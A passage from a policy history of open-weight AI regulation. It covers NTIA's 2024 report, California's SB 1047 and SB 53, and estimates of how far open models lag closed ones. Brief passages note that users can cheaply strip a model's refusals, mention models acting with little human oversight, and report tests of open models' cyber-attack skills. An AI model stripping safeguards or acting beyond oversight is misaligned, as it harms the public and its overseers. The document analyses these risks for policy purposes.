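| MIRI | Loss of control, and misuse by malicious or careless people | Make them more open | Publish only with confidence of no significant harm, and give researchers limited access to the rest |
| Center for AI Policy | High-risk models spreading | Improve monitoring and forecasting | Keep the weights of high-risk models from wide release |
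| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | Pandemics | No export controls yet | Prepare narrow controls in case they become necessary |
| The Future Society | Dangerous models, but also a concentrated market | Avoid overly strict rules | Set risk thresholds, with safety measures that depend on test results |
| EleutherAI | Costly restrictions that achieve little | Keep them open | In the comment Biderman signed, substantial evidence before substantive requirements |
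| Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology | Concentrated power and rules based on speculative risks | Keep them open | Judge marginal risk, and avoid broad export controls |
| OpenAI | Catastrophic misuse | Allow both open and closed release | Test the costliest models and reduce any high risk before release |

None of the organizations asked the government to withdraw or ban a model that was already public. MIRI and EleutherAI were on the same side about the models of early 2024. None of the organizations claimed in their comments, as Elmore had the previous autumn, that Meta's models were fundamentally unsafe.

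The AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA)* (2024) separates four parts of a threshold: what it is meant to capture, how to measure that, the value that counts as too high, and what happens when a model exceeds it. In the executive order, these might be advanced ability, training compute, 10²⁶ FLOP and a duty to give the government information. Most of the groups were willing to accept thresholds that trigger testing. They disagreed about thresholds that would stop a developer from publishing a model, and about who would have to prove that a model had crossed one.

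The two sides disagreed partly about what the government should do in 2024, even though neither wanted controls on any existing model. The Mozilla letter warned about export controls, while the Johns Hopkins request was to prepare them. If the government has to write export controls or create a licensing office before a dangerous model appears, it has to begin early, and open developers then have to trust it not to use the new powers too widely.

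The working group, whose members came from several disciplines and sectors, proposed a compromise it called "precautionary friction". Developers would accept small delays and tests in proportion to the risk of a release, while government policy would otherwise favour openness. This would suit a model that is probably safe, but it gives little guidance on a model that fails its tests, which was the case MIRI cared about.

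### NTIA's three options

NTIA's July 2024 report considered whether the government should restrict the weights of some models, monitor developments and prepare to act, or accept open release and perhaps promote it.

Restrictions could include bans on publication, export controls, licences or compulsory staged release. They might keep a model trained on biological data away from attackers and deny rival countries models to build on. But they would slow safety research, reduce outside scrutiny and perhaps drive investment abroad. They would have little effect if other countries kept publishing similar models, and none on the small image models used for much of the existing abuse. Some commenters thought the First Amendment protected publishing weights.

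Promoting openness, such as through subsidies or government purchasing, would put the least burden on developers and might help universities regain ground lost to companies. NTIA objected that this approach would leave the government less able to anticipate dangers. If an open model did create new biological or cyber threats, anyone from a foreign state to an amateur could use it.

NTIA therefore chose monitoring, because a ban would have prevented people from gathering evidence on whether one was necessary, and not intervening would have left the government unprepared. Monitoring would cost public money and require companies to disclose information, and NTIA admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them.

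NTIA agreed with the Stanford and Princeton researchers on the burden of proof, and would let developers go on publishing weights unless there was enough evidence of marginal risk. It would consider intervening only if the marginal risks "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefits. This test is far more permissive than MIRI's demand for confidence that a release will not cause significant harm. A model with large dangers and equally large benefits would stay available under NTIA's test but fail MIRI's.

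NTIA gave loss of control, MIRI's main subject, little more than an endnote. It called the risk "as-yet speculative" and said AI agents were still too limited to justify discussing it in depth. The endnote did acknowledge that people with open weights can remove safeguards and give a model more permissions than its developer intended. NTIA's judgement that models gave weapon makers no more help than the internet no longer holds, at least for work at a computer, as the 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues showed.

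### Collecting, evaluating and acting

NTIA wanted the government to collect evidence by standardizing audits of powerful models and, where the law allowed, requiring them. The audits would include closed models, because their abilities tend to show what open ones will be able to do later. It also recommended government research, money for outside research, and access to some closed models for independent researchers. For each risk, officials would choose indicators to watch and thresholds at which to consider acting.

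They would then evaluate the evidence by comparing the indicators with the thresholds, tracking the capability gap, which NTIA called the policymaking runway, and hiring people with the necessary expertise. Possible actions ranged from preventing all public access to a model, to allowing only hosted versions, to measures that do not restrict the weights, such as better email filters or controls on materials. NTIA mentioned the export control law, which the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had suggested, as one possible source of authority, but did not examine whether it would be enough.

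An appendix works through an example in which AI helps people make a weapon. Officials would ask how much training someone needs to make it with a model's help, and how hard the materials are to get. The answers point to some options:

| Source of materials | Average person | Hobbyist or bachelor's degree | Specialist master's degree | Specialist doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet | Any of the three | Any of the three | Any of the three | Materials or fine-tuning |
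| Specialist supplier, no legal limits | Any of the three | Any of the three | Weights or materials | Materials |
| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Any of the three | Any of the three | Weights or materials | Nothing |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Weights | Weights | Nothing | Nothing |

"Weights" means restricting access to certain classes of models, including closed ones. "Materials" means restricting what people can buy, and "fine-tuning" means security controls on changing closed models through an API. If someone with a master's degree could make the weapon with unregulated materials from a specialist supplier, officials would consider restricting either the models or the materials.

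NTIA stressed that the table illustrates a method and does not propose thresholds. Still, restricting models is an option in 11 of the 16 cells, so NTIA was prepared to consider it in fairly ordinary circumstances. The table covers what a person can do with AI but not what open weights add beyond closed models, so an agency would still have to work out the marginal risk separately. It would also need to test the best closed models early enough to act before an open model caught up, and could easily be too late if it had to negotiate access to each closed model.

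### Reactions

Supporters of open weights welcomed the recommendation to preserve openness. Nick Garcia of Public Knowledge, a group that campaigns on technology and consumer rights, called it "an important policy landmark" and said NTIA had found that many arguments for restrictions lacked concrete evidence. His summary is accurate but leaves out NTIA's conclusion that the evidence also did not rule out future restrictions.

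In *NTIA's Balanced Approach*, Venzke (2024), a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, praised NTIA for rejecting flat bans unsupported by evidence. Venzke argued that monitoring was more than waiting to see what happened, because the government would have to invest in staff and expertise. Venzke also wanted the government to act against harmful uses by enforcing civil rights law and requiring tests and audits, and did not want open models to get "a free pass".

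Groups that had asked for limits got less of what they wanted. NTIA made the Center for AI Policy's request for better monitoring and forecasting the core of its recommendations, but left the group's request to keep high-risk weights private as an option for later. It adopted MIRI's idea of researcher access to closed models, but not MIRI's standard for release. Much depended on whether the government would build the capacity that NTIA said the government lacked. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the order that had commissioned the report.

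## 2024: California's SB 1047 and open models

While NTIA was still reviewing public comments, safety groups had to take sides on a bill. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for catastrophic dangers and hold back any that posed an unreasonable risk.

In California, outside organizations can sponsor a bill, which means they help shape it and campaign for it. SB 1047's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund (the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm), Encode Justice (a youth-led group), and Economic Security California Action. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), also lists The Future Society as a supporter. EleutherAI was among the bill's critics.

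### Which models the bill covered

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to open and closed models alike. The version legislators passed in August covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, if the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Biden's executive order had used the same compute threshold.

The February version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) set no dollar threshold. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024, and others likely to perform about as well on standard benchmarks. A volunteer group that built a model as capable as the 2024 frontier a few years later, at low cost, would have had the same duties as Google.

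Adding the dollar figure largely removed that problem. Suppose 10²⁶ FLOP costs exactly $100 million and the price of computing then halves. The same training run would cost $50 million, so the bill would no longer cover it. A developer would have to use more than 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to be covered. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute figure, but only legislators could have changed the dollar figure. But a model can be dangerous without being expensive, as Bas had warned in Europe. The Assembly committee accepted that legislators might one day have to revise the amount.

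### Who answered for a fine-tuned copy

Much of the argument was about what other people do to a model after downloading it. The February version of the bill made the original developer responsible for every copy, however much someone else had altered it. The 5 June version ended that responsibility once someone had fine-tuned the model with more than 25 percent of the original compute. Under the final text, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model and took on the developer's duties.

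If 10²⁶ FLOP costs $100 million, the rules for a published model work out like this:

| Fine-tuning by someone else | Cost | Who answers for the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Enough to remove the refusals | Perhaps a few hundred dollars | The original developer, on the supporters' reading |
| 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $15 million | The original developer |
| 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $40 million | Whoever did the fine-tuning |

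The first row is uncertain because the final text oddly defined a fine-tuned "derivative" as a copy altered with no more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP but at a cost of *more* than $10 million. Read literally, this leaves out every alteration costing $10 million or less, including the removal of safeguards, the alteration that worried safety groups most. It was probably a mistake. The supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes a derivative as any copy or modified version. A court might have held the developer responsible anyway, on the ground that the original model had helped cause the harm.

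### The shutdown requirement

Developers of open models objected most loudly to the shutdown requirement. The February text required developers to be able to fully shut down a covered model unless they could certify that it had no hazardous capability and was not close to having one. Developers could not fully shut down a model once they had published its weights, because that meant stopping the model and all its copies and derivatives on every computer in the possession of "a person", which could be any individual or company.

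In May, Wiener (2024), in *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, insisted that the duty ended when a developer published the weights. The February wording does not obviously support this, and legislators rewrote it more than once:

| Version | What the developer had to be able to shut down |
|---|---|
| 7 February | The model and all copies and derivatives, on any person's computers |
| 5 June | The same, but only on computers belonging to the original developer or the operator of a large computing cluster, and not for models under a standard licence offered without negotiation |
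| Final text, August | Training, and any models and derivatives that the developer controls |

The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the June exclusions were too hard to interpret, and the Assembly committee simplified them. Under the final wording, a developer that published weights had to be able to shut down its own copies of the model, but not copies held by others. Companies that rented out very large computing clusters still had to be able to cut off customers using enough computing to train a covered model, which might have included someone running a downloaded model at that scale.

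The complaint continued after the wording changed. On 7 August, Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, wrote in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) that kill switches would "decimate" the businesses built around AI models, because no entrepreneur would build on something its developer could switch off. Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, answered that developers did not have to be able to shut down models that were no longer in their possession. He was right about published weights. Lofgren's worry fits closed models better, since their developers can already withdraw them at any time.

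### Liability for severe harm

The bill addressed "critical harm", which it defined to include mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and either mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The definition also covered harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime for a person, and other harms of comparable gravity. The bill therefore dealt with both misuse and loss of control.

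Only the state's Attorney General could sue a developer under the bill's safety rules. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of compute, the maximum would be $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one. The Attorney General could also seek damages, which the bill did not cap.

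Wiener had rejected the automatic liability that Gopal and colleagues wanted for developers whose weights get out. Under SB 1047, a court would instead have considered whether the developer took reasonable care, partly by comparing its safety protocol with those of similar developers.

In his May letter, Wiener also claimed to follow the Stanford and Princeton researchers in focusing on marginal risk. The bill's final text excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find from a source other than a covered model. A developer could therefore point to a search engine, but not to a rival's equally dangerous open model, which ruled out roughly the excuse Krueger had complained about. Another clause might still have allowed that excuse, because it excluded harm that the developer's own release had not caused or materially enabled. In their summary, the bill's supporters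 expected judges to ask whether the attacker could have done the same damage anyway.

### Supporters and critics

Bengio and Hinton, two of the best-known researchers in the field, supported the bill. Their 2024 *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and pointed out that it had no licensing regime. That made the bill milder than what the Center for AI Policy was seeking from Congress.

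The day after that letter, Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to Wiener. They supported the bill's goals and praised CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers and startups, but wanted changes to the bill's basic structure. They made four main objections:

- The bill required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause critical harm, and nobody could tell how much assurance that was.
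- Developers could not responsibly certify what other people's altered copies would do.
- A new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, had too much freedom to decide which models the bill covered, and startups and universities would soon pass the compute threshold.
- The definition of open source left out models released with some legal or technical limits.

The amendments later that month dealt with much of this. Legislators replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", abolished the Frontier Model Division and deleted the definition of open source. They moved responsibility for the thresholds to an existing agency, under a board with a seat for someone from the open-source community. The worry about universities was already weak, since few of them will spend $100 million on one training run. But the bill still made developers responsible for altered copies of their models, and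 Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) still asked Governor Gavin Newsom to consider the serious harm the bill might do to open source.

In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) declined to support the bill unless legislators amended it. It did not want the state to enforce detailed safety standards before any harm had occurred, because it thought nobody yet knew which practices worked. It wanted companies to be required to publish a safety plan, be honest about following it, and share liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe. It also suggested treating a fine-tuned model as new only if the fine-tuning cost at least $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever was higher.

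On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and Anthropic's own proposal. It thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain. Anthropic's remaining concerns, such as the state's power to seek court orders before any harm, were not about open weights.

Both sides compared AI with ordinary products. The Mozilla letter argued that the makers of a word processor cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. Anthropic agreed that a laptop manufacturer is not to blame if a terrorist uses its machine to plan an attack, but thought AI was different because developers can in principle train a model to refuse. This is a good reason to hold Anthropic responsible for Claude, but a weaker one for holding developers responsible for published weights, since Lermen and colleagues had shown how cheaply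 a user can remove the refusals. Developers of open weights still decide whether to publish, however, and the makers of a word processor have no comparable reason to hold back.

Several companies opposed the bill. According to a Reuters report in ThePrint, Google and Meta raised concerns, and OpenAI preferred federal regulation. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation. These companies had money at stake, as did Anthropic, which could probably afford compliance more easily than a smaller competitor.

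### Whether it would have stopped open releases

Some opponents described the bill as a ban on open source. A more careful coalition letter, reproduced on the R Street Institute's page *Coalition letter on California bill SB 1047*, conceded that the bill would not ban any existing open model, but called it "a gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier". The letter also warned that this phase-out could slow interpretability and safety research, much as Millidge had argued.

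In June the Assembly committee estimated that the most advanced models had used about a tenth of the compute that would trigger the bill. Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in July, which was still well under half the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The bill would not have affected any open model released that year, but it could soon have applied to Meta's next generation, because the law firm Foley & Lardner expected models to pass the threshold within a year.

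A developer could still publish the weights of a covered model if testing found no serious danger, and Wiener thought that even the next generation of models probably wouldn't have the dangerous abilities the bill targeted. The more realistic fear, which Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported, was that a company like Meta would close its models to avoid the legal risk, leaving nothing for startups that could not afford to train their own. A group like EleutherAI would have had no duties under the bill but could have lost access to models it wanted to study. It is hard to know whether Meta would have closed its models, and it had reasons to say it would either way.

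### Whether open developers could have complied

Before releasing a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, publish a safety protocol and test what the model could do, including after other people had modified it. From 2026, the bill would also have required an outside audit every year. Meta could have met these requirements for a model that turned out to be harmless.

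Dangerous models were a harder case under SB 1047. Developers had to take reasonable care to install safeguards that would keep a model and its derivatives from causing critical harm, and could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. The Assembly committee noted that the original developer would be responsible for a model even after someone else had fine-tuned it with nearly a third as much compute as the minimum for a covered model, and wrote, "It is not clear that this is possible."

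The committee used GPT-4 as its example. According to leaked figures, OpenAI trained it on about 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, while OpenAI's guidance suggested that fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens, about 65 million times fewer, could start to change a model's behaviour. Lawmakers kept the threshold and gave the state a way to revise it from 2027.

A developer might have persuaded a court that removing dangerous material from the training data was reasonable care. Without that defence, the only safe way to comply was to keep the weights private, as GovAI had recommended for models of this kind. The bill probably did protect open release "in the vast majority of cases", as Wiener had promised, but the exceptions were the cases that most worried its sponsors.

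### The veto and SB 53

The Assembly passed the final bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate passed it by 30 to 9 the next day, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. According to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*, he objected that the bill regulated models by size and cost rather than by use, so it would miss small models in risky settings and burden large ones in harmless settings. This objection applies equally to open and closed models.

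Newsom then convened a group of AI experts, and Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on their recommendations. Newsom signed it in September 2025. According to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, the law requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report the most critical safety incidents, protects whistleblowers, and has the state set up a public computing cluster. SB 53 kept SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but it reserves its fuller duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue instead of using a model's training cost.

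SB 53 dropped the shutdown requirement, the compulsory audits and the rule against releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. It also dropped SB 1047's special rules on liability for catastrophes, although ordinary negligence law still applies. It does not exempt open weights. A company the size of Meta has to disclose how it assesses catastrophic risks, but SB 53 does not stop it from publishing the weights if the assessment finds a serious risk. Open developers will find it harder to report incidents because they cannot monitor other people's copies.

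## How far open models lag behind closed ones, and why it divides safety groups

A law like SB 1047 can keep a dangerous ability out of public reach only if it takes effect before someone publishes a model that has it. How long a government has to act depends on the capability gap, the time between a closed model reaching an ability and an open-weight model matching it. In its 2024 consultation, NTIA asked commenters to estimate this gap and how they expected it to change. Even estimates that started from the same closed model, GPT-3.5, ranged from eight months to about two years.

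### Two estimates from the same closed model

MIRI estimated the lag from one pair of models. It dated OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to March 2022 and noted that Mixtral 8x7B, which Mistral released in December 2023, seemed about as good. MIRI rounded the 21-month gap to two years and thought open models might therefore match the closed systems of March 2024 by early 2026, though it called this a naive reading.

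Stability AI's *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) gives three examples of how long open models took to catch up. EleutherAI's GPT-J took about 28 months to approach GPT-2. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, Llama 2 took about eight months to rival GPT-3.5, and Falcon-180B took about ten months to overtake it.

So both organizations measured from GPT-3.5 and got very different answers. Stability AI's figures work only if the clock starts in November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The choice of start date moves every result by eight months:

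| Open model | Released | Months after March 2022 | Months after November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 16 | 8 |
| Falcon-180B | September 2023 | 18 | 10 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | 21 | 13 |

The rest of the difference comes from which open model counts as the first match. MIRI chose Mixtral, the last of the three to appear.

MIRI, which wanted limits on future releases, cited its two-year figure as evidence that powerful weights would become public unless governments regulated them. Stability AI, which publishes weights, told NTIA to assume that open equivalents would quickly follow closed models, and opposed licensing them before release.

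Others were wary of putting a number on the lag. Hugging Face wrote in its *2024 NTIA Response* (2024) that timelines vary with a model's usefulness and cost. CNAS (2024) thought growing costs and secrecy might lengthen the lag.

### What happened to MIRI's projection

Open models caught up much sooner than MIRI had projected. TIME reported in November 2024 that a study by Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks trends in AI, found that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had matched the first version of GPT-4. Meta released the Llama model in July 2024, four months after MIRI made its projection.

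GPT-4 was already a year old when MIRI made its projection, so Claude 3 Opus, released by Anthropic in March 2024, is a fairer test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* matches each leading open model with the earliest closed model that had the same score on an index from the company Artificial Analysis. It matches Claude 3 Opus with DeepSeek V3, which was released 9.8 months later, in December 2024. Open models therefore caught up more than a year sooner than MIRI projected.

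By early 2026 open models were far ahead of the closed models of 2024. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The open model Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scores 148.2, compared with 126.0 for the original GPT-4 and 129.4 for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. It also scores slightly higher than OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, which has 147.3.

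### Matching models on benchmarks

Researchers usually measure the lag by finding the first open model to match a closed model's score on a test, then counting the time between the two releases. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and Meta released Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024, so the lag was 16 months. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that Llama also took more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning coding problems.

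The same method gives two lags for OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. OpenAI released a preview on 12 September 2024 and the full version on 5 December. DeepSeek published R1, which performed about as well as o1, on 20 January 2025, a little over four months after the preview and less than seven weeks after the full version. Someone arguing that open models have caught up will quote the shorter lag, but the preview had already shown what this kind of training could do.

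It is also hard to say when two models are equal. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. That is above GPT-5 (150.0), released eight months earlier, and below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), released five months earlier. But the uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6's score is 148.4 to 159.3, which extends from below GPT-5 to above GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days later. Averaging over several releases helps, but a difference of a month or two between published estimates of the lag probably means very little.

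The measured gap depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks, eight of them private, meaning their questions are not published. Open models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind on the private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones. A likely reason is that developers can train on public questions, or on very similar material, which raises scores more than it improves the ability being tested. If so, public benchmarks make open models look closer to closed ones than they are.

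### Training compute

Another approach compares how much computation developers used to train their models, but it makes open models look further behind than they are. Kimi K2.5 is much better than GPT-4, though Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained it with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a little over a quarter of the 2.1 × 10²⁵ that OpenAI used for GPT-4 nearly three years earlier.

Better training methods explain most of this. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight to nine months, as Stability AI told NTIA, it fell by a factor of about 14 to 19 in the 34 months between the two releases. Matching GPT-4 would then have taken 1.1 to 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by January 2026, and Moonshot used about four or five times that. Compute helps in guessing who will be able to train what, but it is a poor measure of how far behind a finished model is.

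This is a problem for laws with thresholds based on training compute. Kimi K2.5 used less than the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the EU presumes systemic risk, but it scores higher overall than Grok 4, a closed model that Epoch AI roughly estimates used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Unless the European Commission separately designated it as posing systemic risk, Moonshot could seek the open-source exemption for a model that would have led the world a year earlier. Bas warned of a similar problem in 2023.

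### Tests of particular abilities

A government worried about cyberattacks needs to know how far open models lag behind closed ones in cyber ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), is the most careful public attempt to measure this. AISI tested two open models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro, in two ways.

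The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code, at four levels of difficulty. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February, so it was four months behind. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind.

The second was a set of simulated attacks on computer networks that the models had to carry out alone. One of these, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best closed model of its time.

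AISI summarized the results as a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It gave less weight to the simulated attacks because it had fewer of them, and because a model might fail them from difficulty with long tasks as well as from lack of cyber skill. It also made no special effort, as a determined attacker would, to get the most out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

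Measuring the lag in months can understate the gap in capability. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models could reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that pace, a model four months behind can handle tasks a little over half as long as the leader's, and one seven months behind about a third as long.

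The open models cost less to run, however. At advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with either of the closed Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one Claude run, which matters if a single success is enough.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open model at its release but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. This less favorable assessment is compatible with AISI's finding that GLM-5.2 matched closed models from February. CAISI compared it with closed models available in June, after the large jump that AISI had seen in April from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

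That jump points to a weakness in every such estimate. An analyst can calculate the lag for an ability only after an open model has matched it. In July 2026 AISI could say how long open models had taken to reach February's level, but it said that this result did not predict how long they would take to reach April's.

### The estimates since 2024

| Date | Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
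| March 2024 | MIRI | GPT-3.5 and Mixtral | About two years |
| March 2024 | Stability AI | GPT-3.5 with Llama 2 and Falcon, on exam questions | Eight and ten months |
| November 2024 | Epoch AI, in TIME | Overall performance | About a year |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Overall index | About three months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Overall index | Four months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | Four to seven months |
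| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About seven months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyber index | Six to seven months |

Epoch AI's latest figure for overall ability is from May 2026. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) put the gap since January at eight points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

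The lag fell sharply around the end of 2024 and has not obviously fallen since. *How far behind are open models?* finds that it was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, while *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that it was widest with DeepSeek V3, less than a month earlier. These findings can be reconciled, because V3 matched a closed model nearly ten months old and R1 then matched one that was only weeks or months old. But they disagree about what followed. The Artificial Analysis index shows leading open models staying two to three and a half months behind, while the 17 benchmarks never again show a gap as small as R1's.

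The evidence so far does not support the worry at CNAS that rising costs would leave open developers further behind. The cost of leading models rose, but open developers learned to get better results with fewer resources.

### The policymaking runway

NTIA called this gap the policymaking runway, meaning the time officials would have to respond to new capabilities in closed models before open models matched them.

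A lag of 16 months, like the one between GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B, would give a government enough time to test a closed model, consult on a rule and perhaps pass it, but a lag of four months would not. NTIA's report came out nine months after President Biden ordered it, and SB 1047 took almost eight months to go from introduction to veto. At the current lag, a government can respond in time only if it has already written the rules and hired the people to apply them.

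AISI describes the lag as preparation time, during which organizations with access to the best closed models can find and fix their own weaknesses. Defenders can't use all of that time, because fixes take time to reach users and can help attackers once published. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. A few months would probably help even less against biological weapons, since vaccines and controls on laboratory materials take much longer to put in place. AISI also warned against using its cyber results to draw conclusions about other abilities.

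The lag is somewhat longer for attackers with little money. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from up to a year earlier. But MIRI pointed out that someone had anonymously posted a link to an unreleased Mistral model on the forum 4chan, and a similar leak from a leading company would eliminate the lag immediately.

### Why the same number supports opposite policies

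When the lag is long, people who favour restrictions can say there is time to design them well, and that a rule aimed at frontier models will affect few open ones. Bas and the sponsors of SB 1047 could both make that argument. But a long lag also makes open models look safer, because people will already have used an equally capable closed model for a year or more. This was part of EleutherAI's and Millidge's case.

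A short lag undermines that reassurance, since the world has had little experience with the capabilities that are about to become available to everyone. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on managing AI risks, said in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities" and that attackers adapt faster than defenders. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, reached the opposite conclusion. His company had used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against an attack, and he argued that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more.

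A short lag also suggests that several developers are close together, so stopping one may achieve little, especially if the others are abroad. Falling costs make the problem worse. NTIA cited an industry rule of thumb that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls by three quarters each year, and noted that this could justify either a broader or a narrower rule. As smaller training runs produce more dangerous models, a threshold may need to cover more runs. But if thousands of people can afford such a run, nobody can enforce a broad rule, and a narrower one might be all that is practical.

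People arguing about this often confuse two gaps. The lag between closed and open models shows how soon a dangerous ability is likely to become public. The effect of a national restriction depends instead on how far the best open models made elsewhere lag behind that country's own. In July 2024 an American rule could have caused some delay, because Meta, the company that had brought open models up to GPT-4's level, is American. A year later the delay would have been much shorter. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scores 140.8, and a model that the Chinese company Alibaba had published eleven days earlier scores 145.8. Stopping OpenAI from publishing would not have prevented anyone from getting a model with that level of general ability.

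So the claim that restrictions are futile was weaker in 2024, when opponents of SB 1047 were making it, than it became later. It is still not a complete argument against restrictions, because an open model that is behind in general can be ahead in one dangerous specialty, as a model trained on virology data might be, and because governments can agree on common rules. The short lag makes such agreements more valuable but leaves less time to negotiate them.

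### Models that companies keep to themselves

All of these estimates measure the lag from when a company announces or releases a closed model, but the ability exists before then. According to Epoch AI's data, OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. Kimi K2.5 overtook o3's score nine months after the release, but 13 months after the announcement. That four-month difference is about as long as the average lag in 2026. The same data includes a Google DeepMind system for mathematics that is marked as unreleased and has no overall score.

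Caution at closed companies can make open models look more threatening than they are, because outside analysts measure the lag from a closed model's release. Suppose a company discovers in January that its new model can find serious flaws in banking software. It spends four months on safeguards and releases the model in May, and an open model matches it in September. The true lag is eight months, but an outside analyst will report four. If the company had spent six months on safeguards, the analyst would report two months and might conclude that open developers were speeding up, when the company had only been more careful.

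The delay might also slow open developers down. Some of them use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, and they cannot do that until they can use the stronger model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model, did much worse than American models at exploiting software flaws. If open developers depend heavily on distillation, the time between a closed model's release and an open model matching it is the better guide to how fast they can follow, and holding back the closed model would postpone the open one too. Holding it back would not have that effect if open developers mostly make their own discoveries.

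The date when officials find out matters most to a government. In the banking example, a government that tested the model in January would have eight months to warn the banks and decide whether to restrict similar open models, compared with four months if it learned about the ability from the product launch.

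## January 2025: responses to DeepSeek-R1

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model that matched a closed model after one of the shortest gaps for any open model. DeepSeek (2025) claimed performance "on par with OpenAI-o1" and released the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell a work with almost no conditions. It also published six smaller models that it had trained on R1's answers, the largest built on Meta's Llama.

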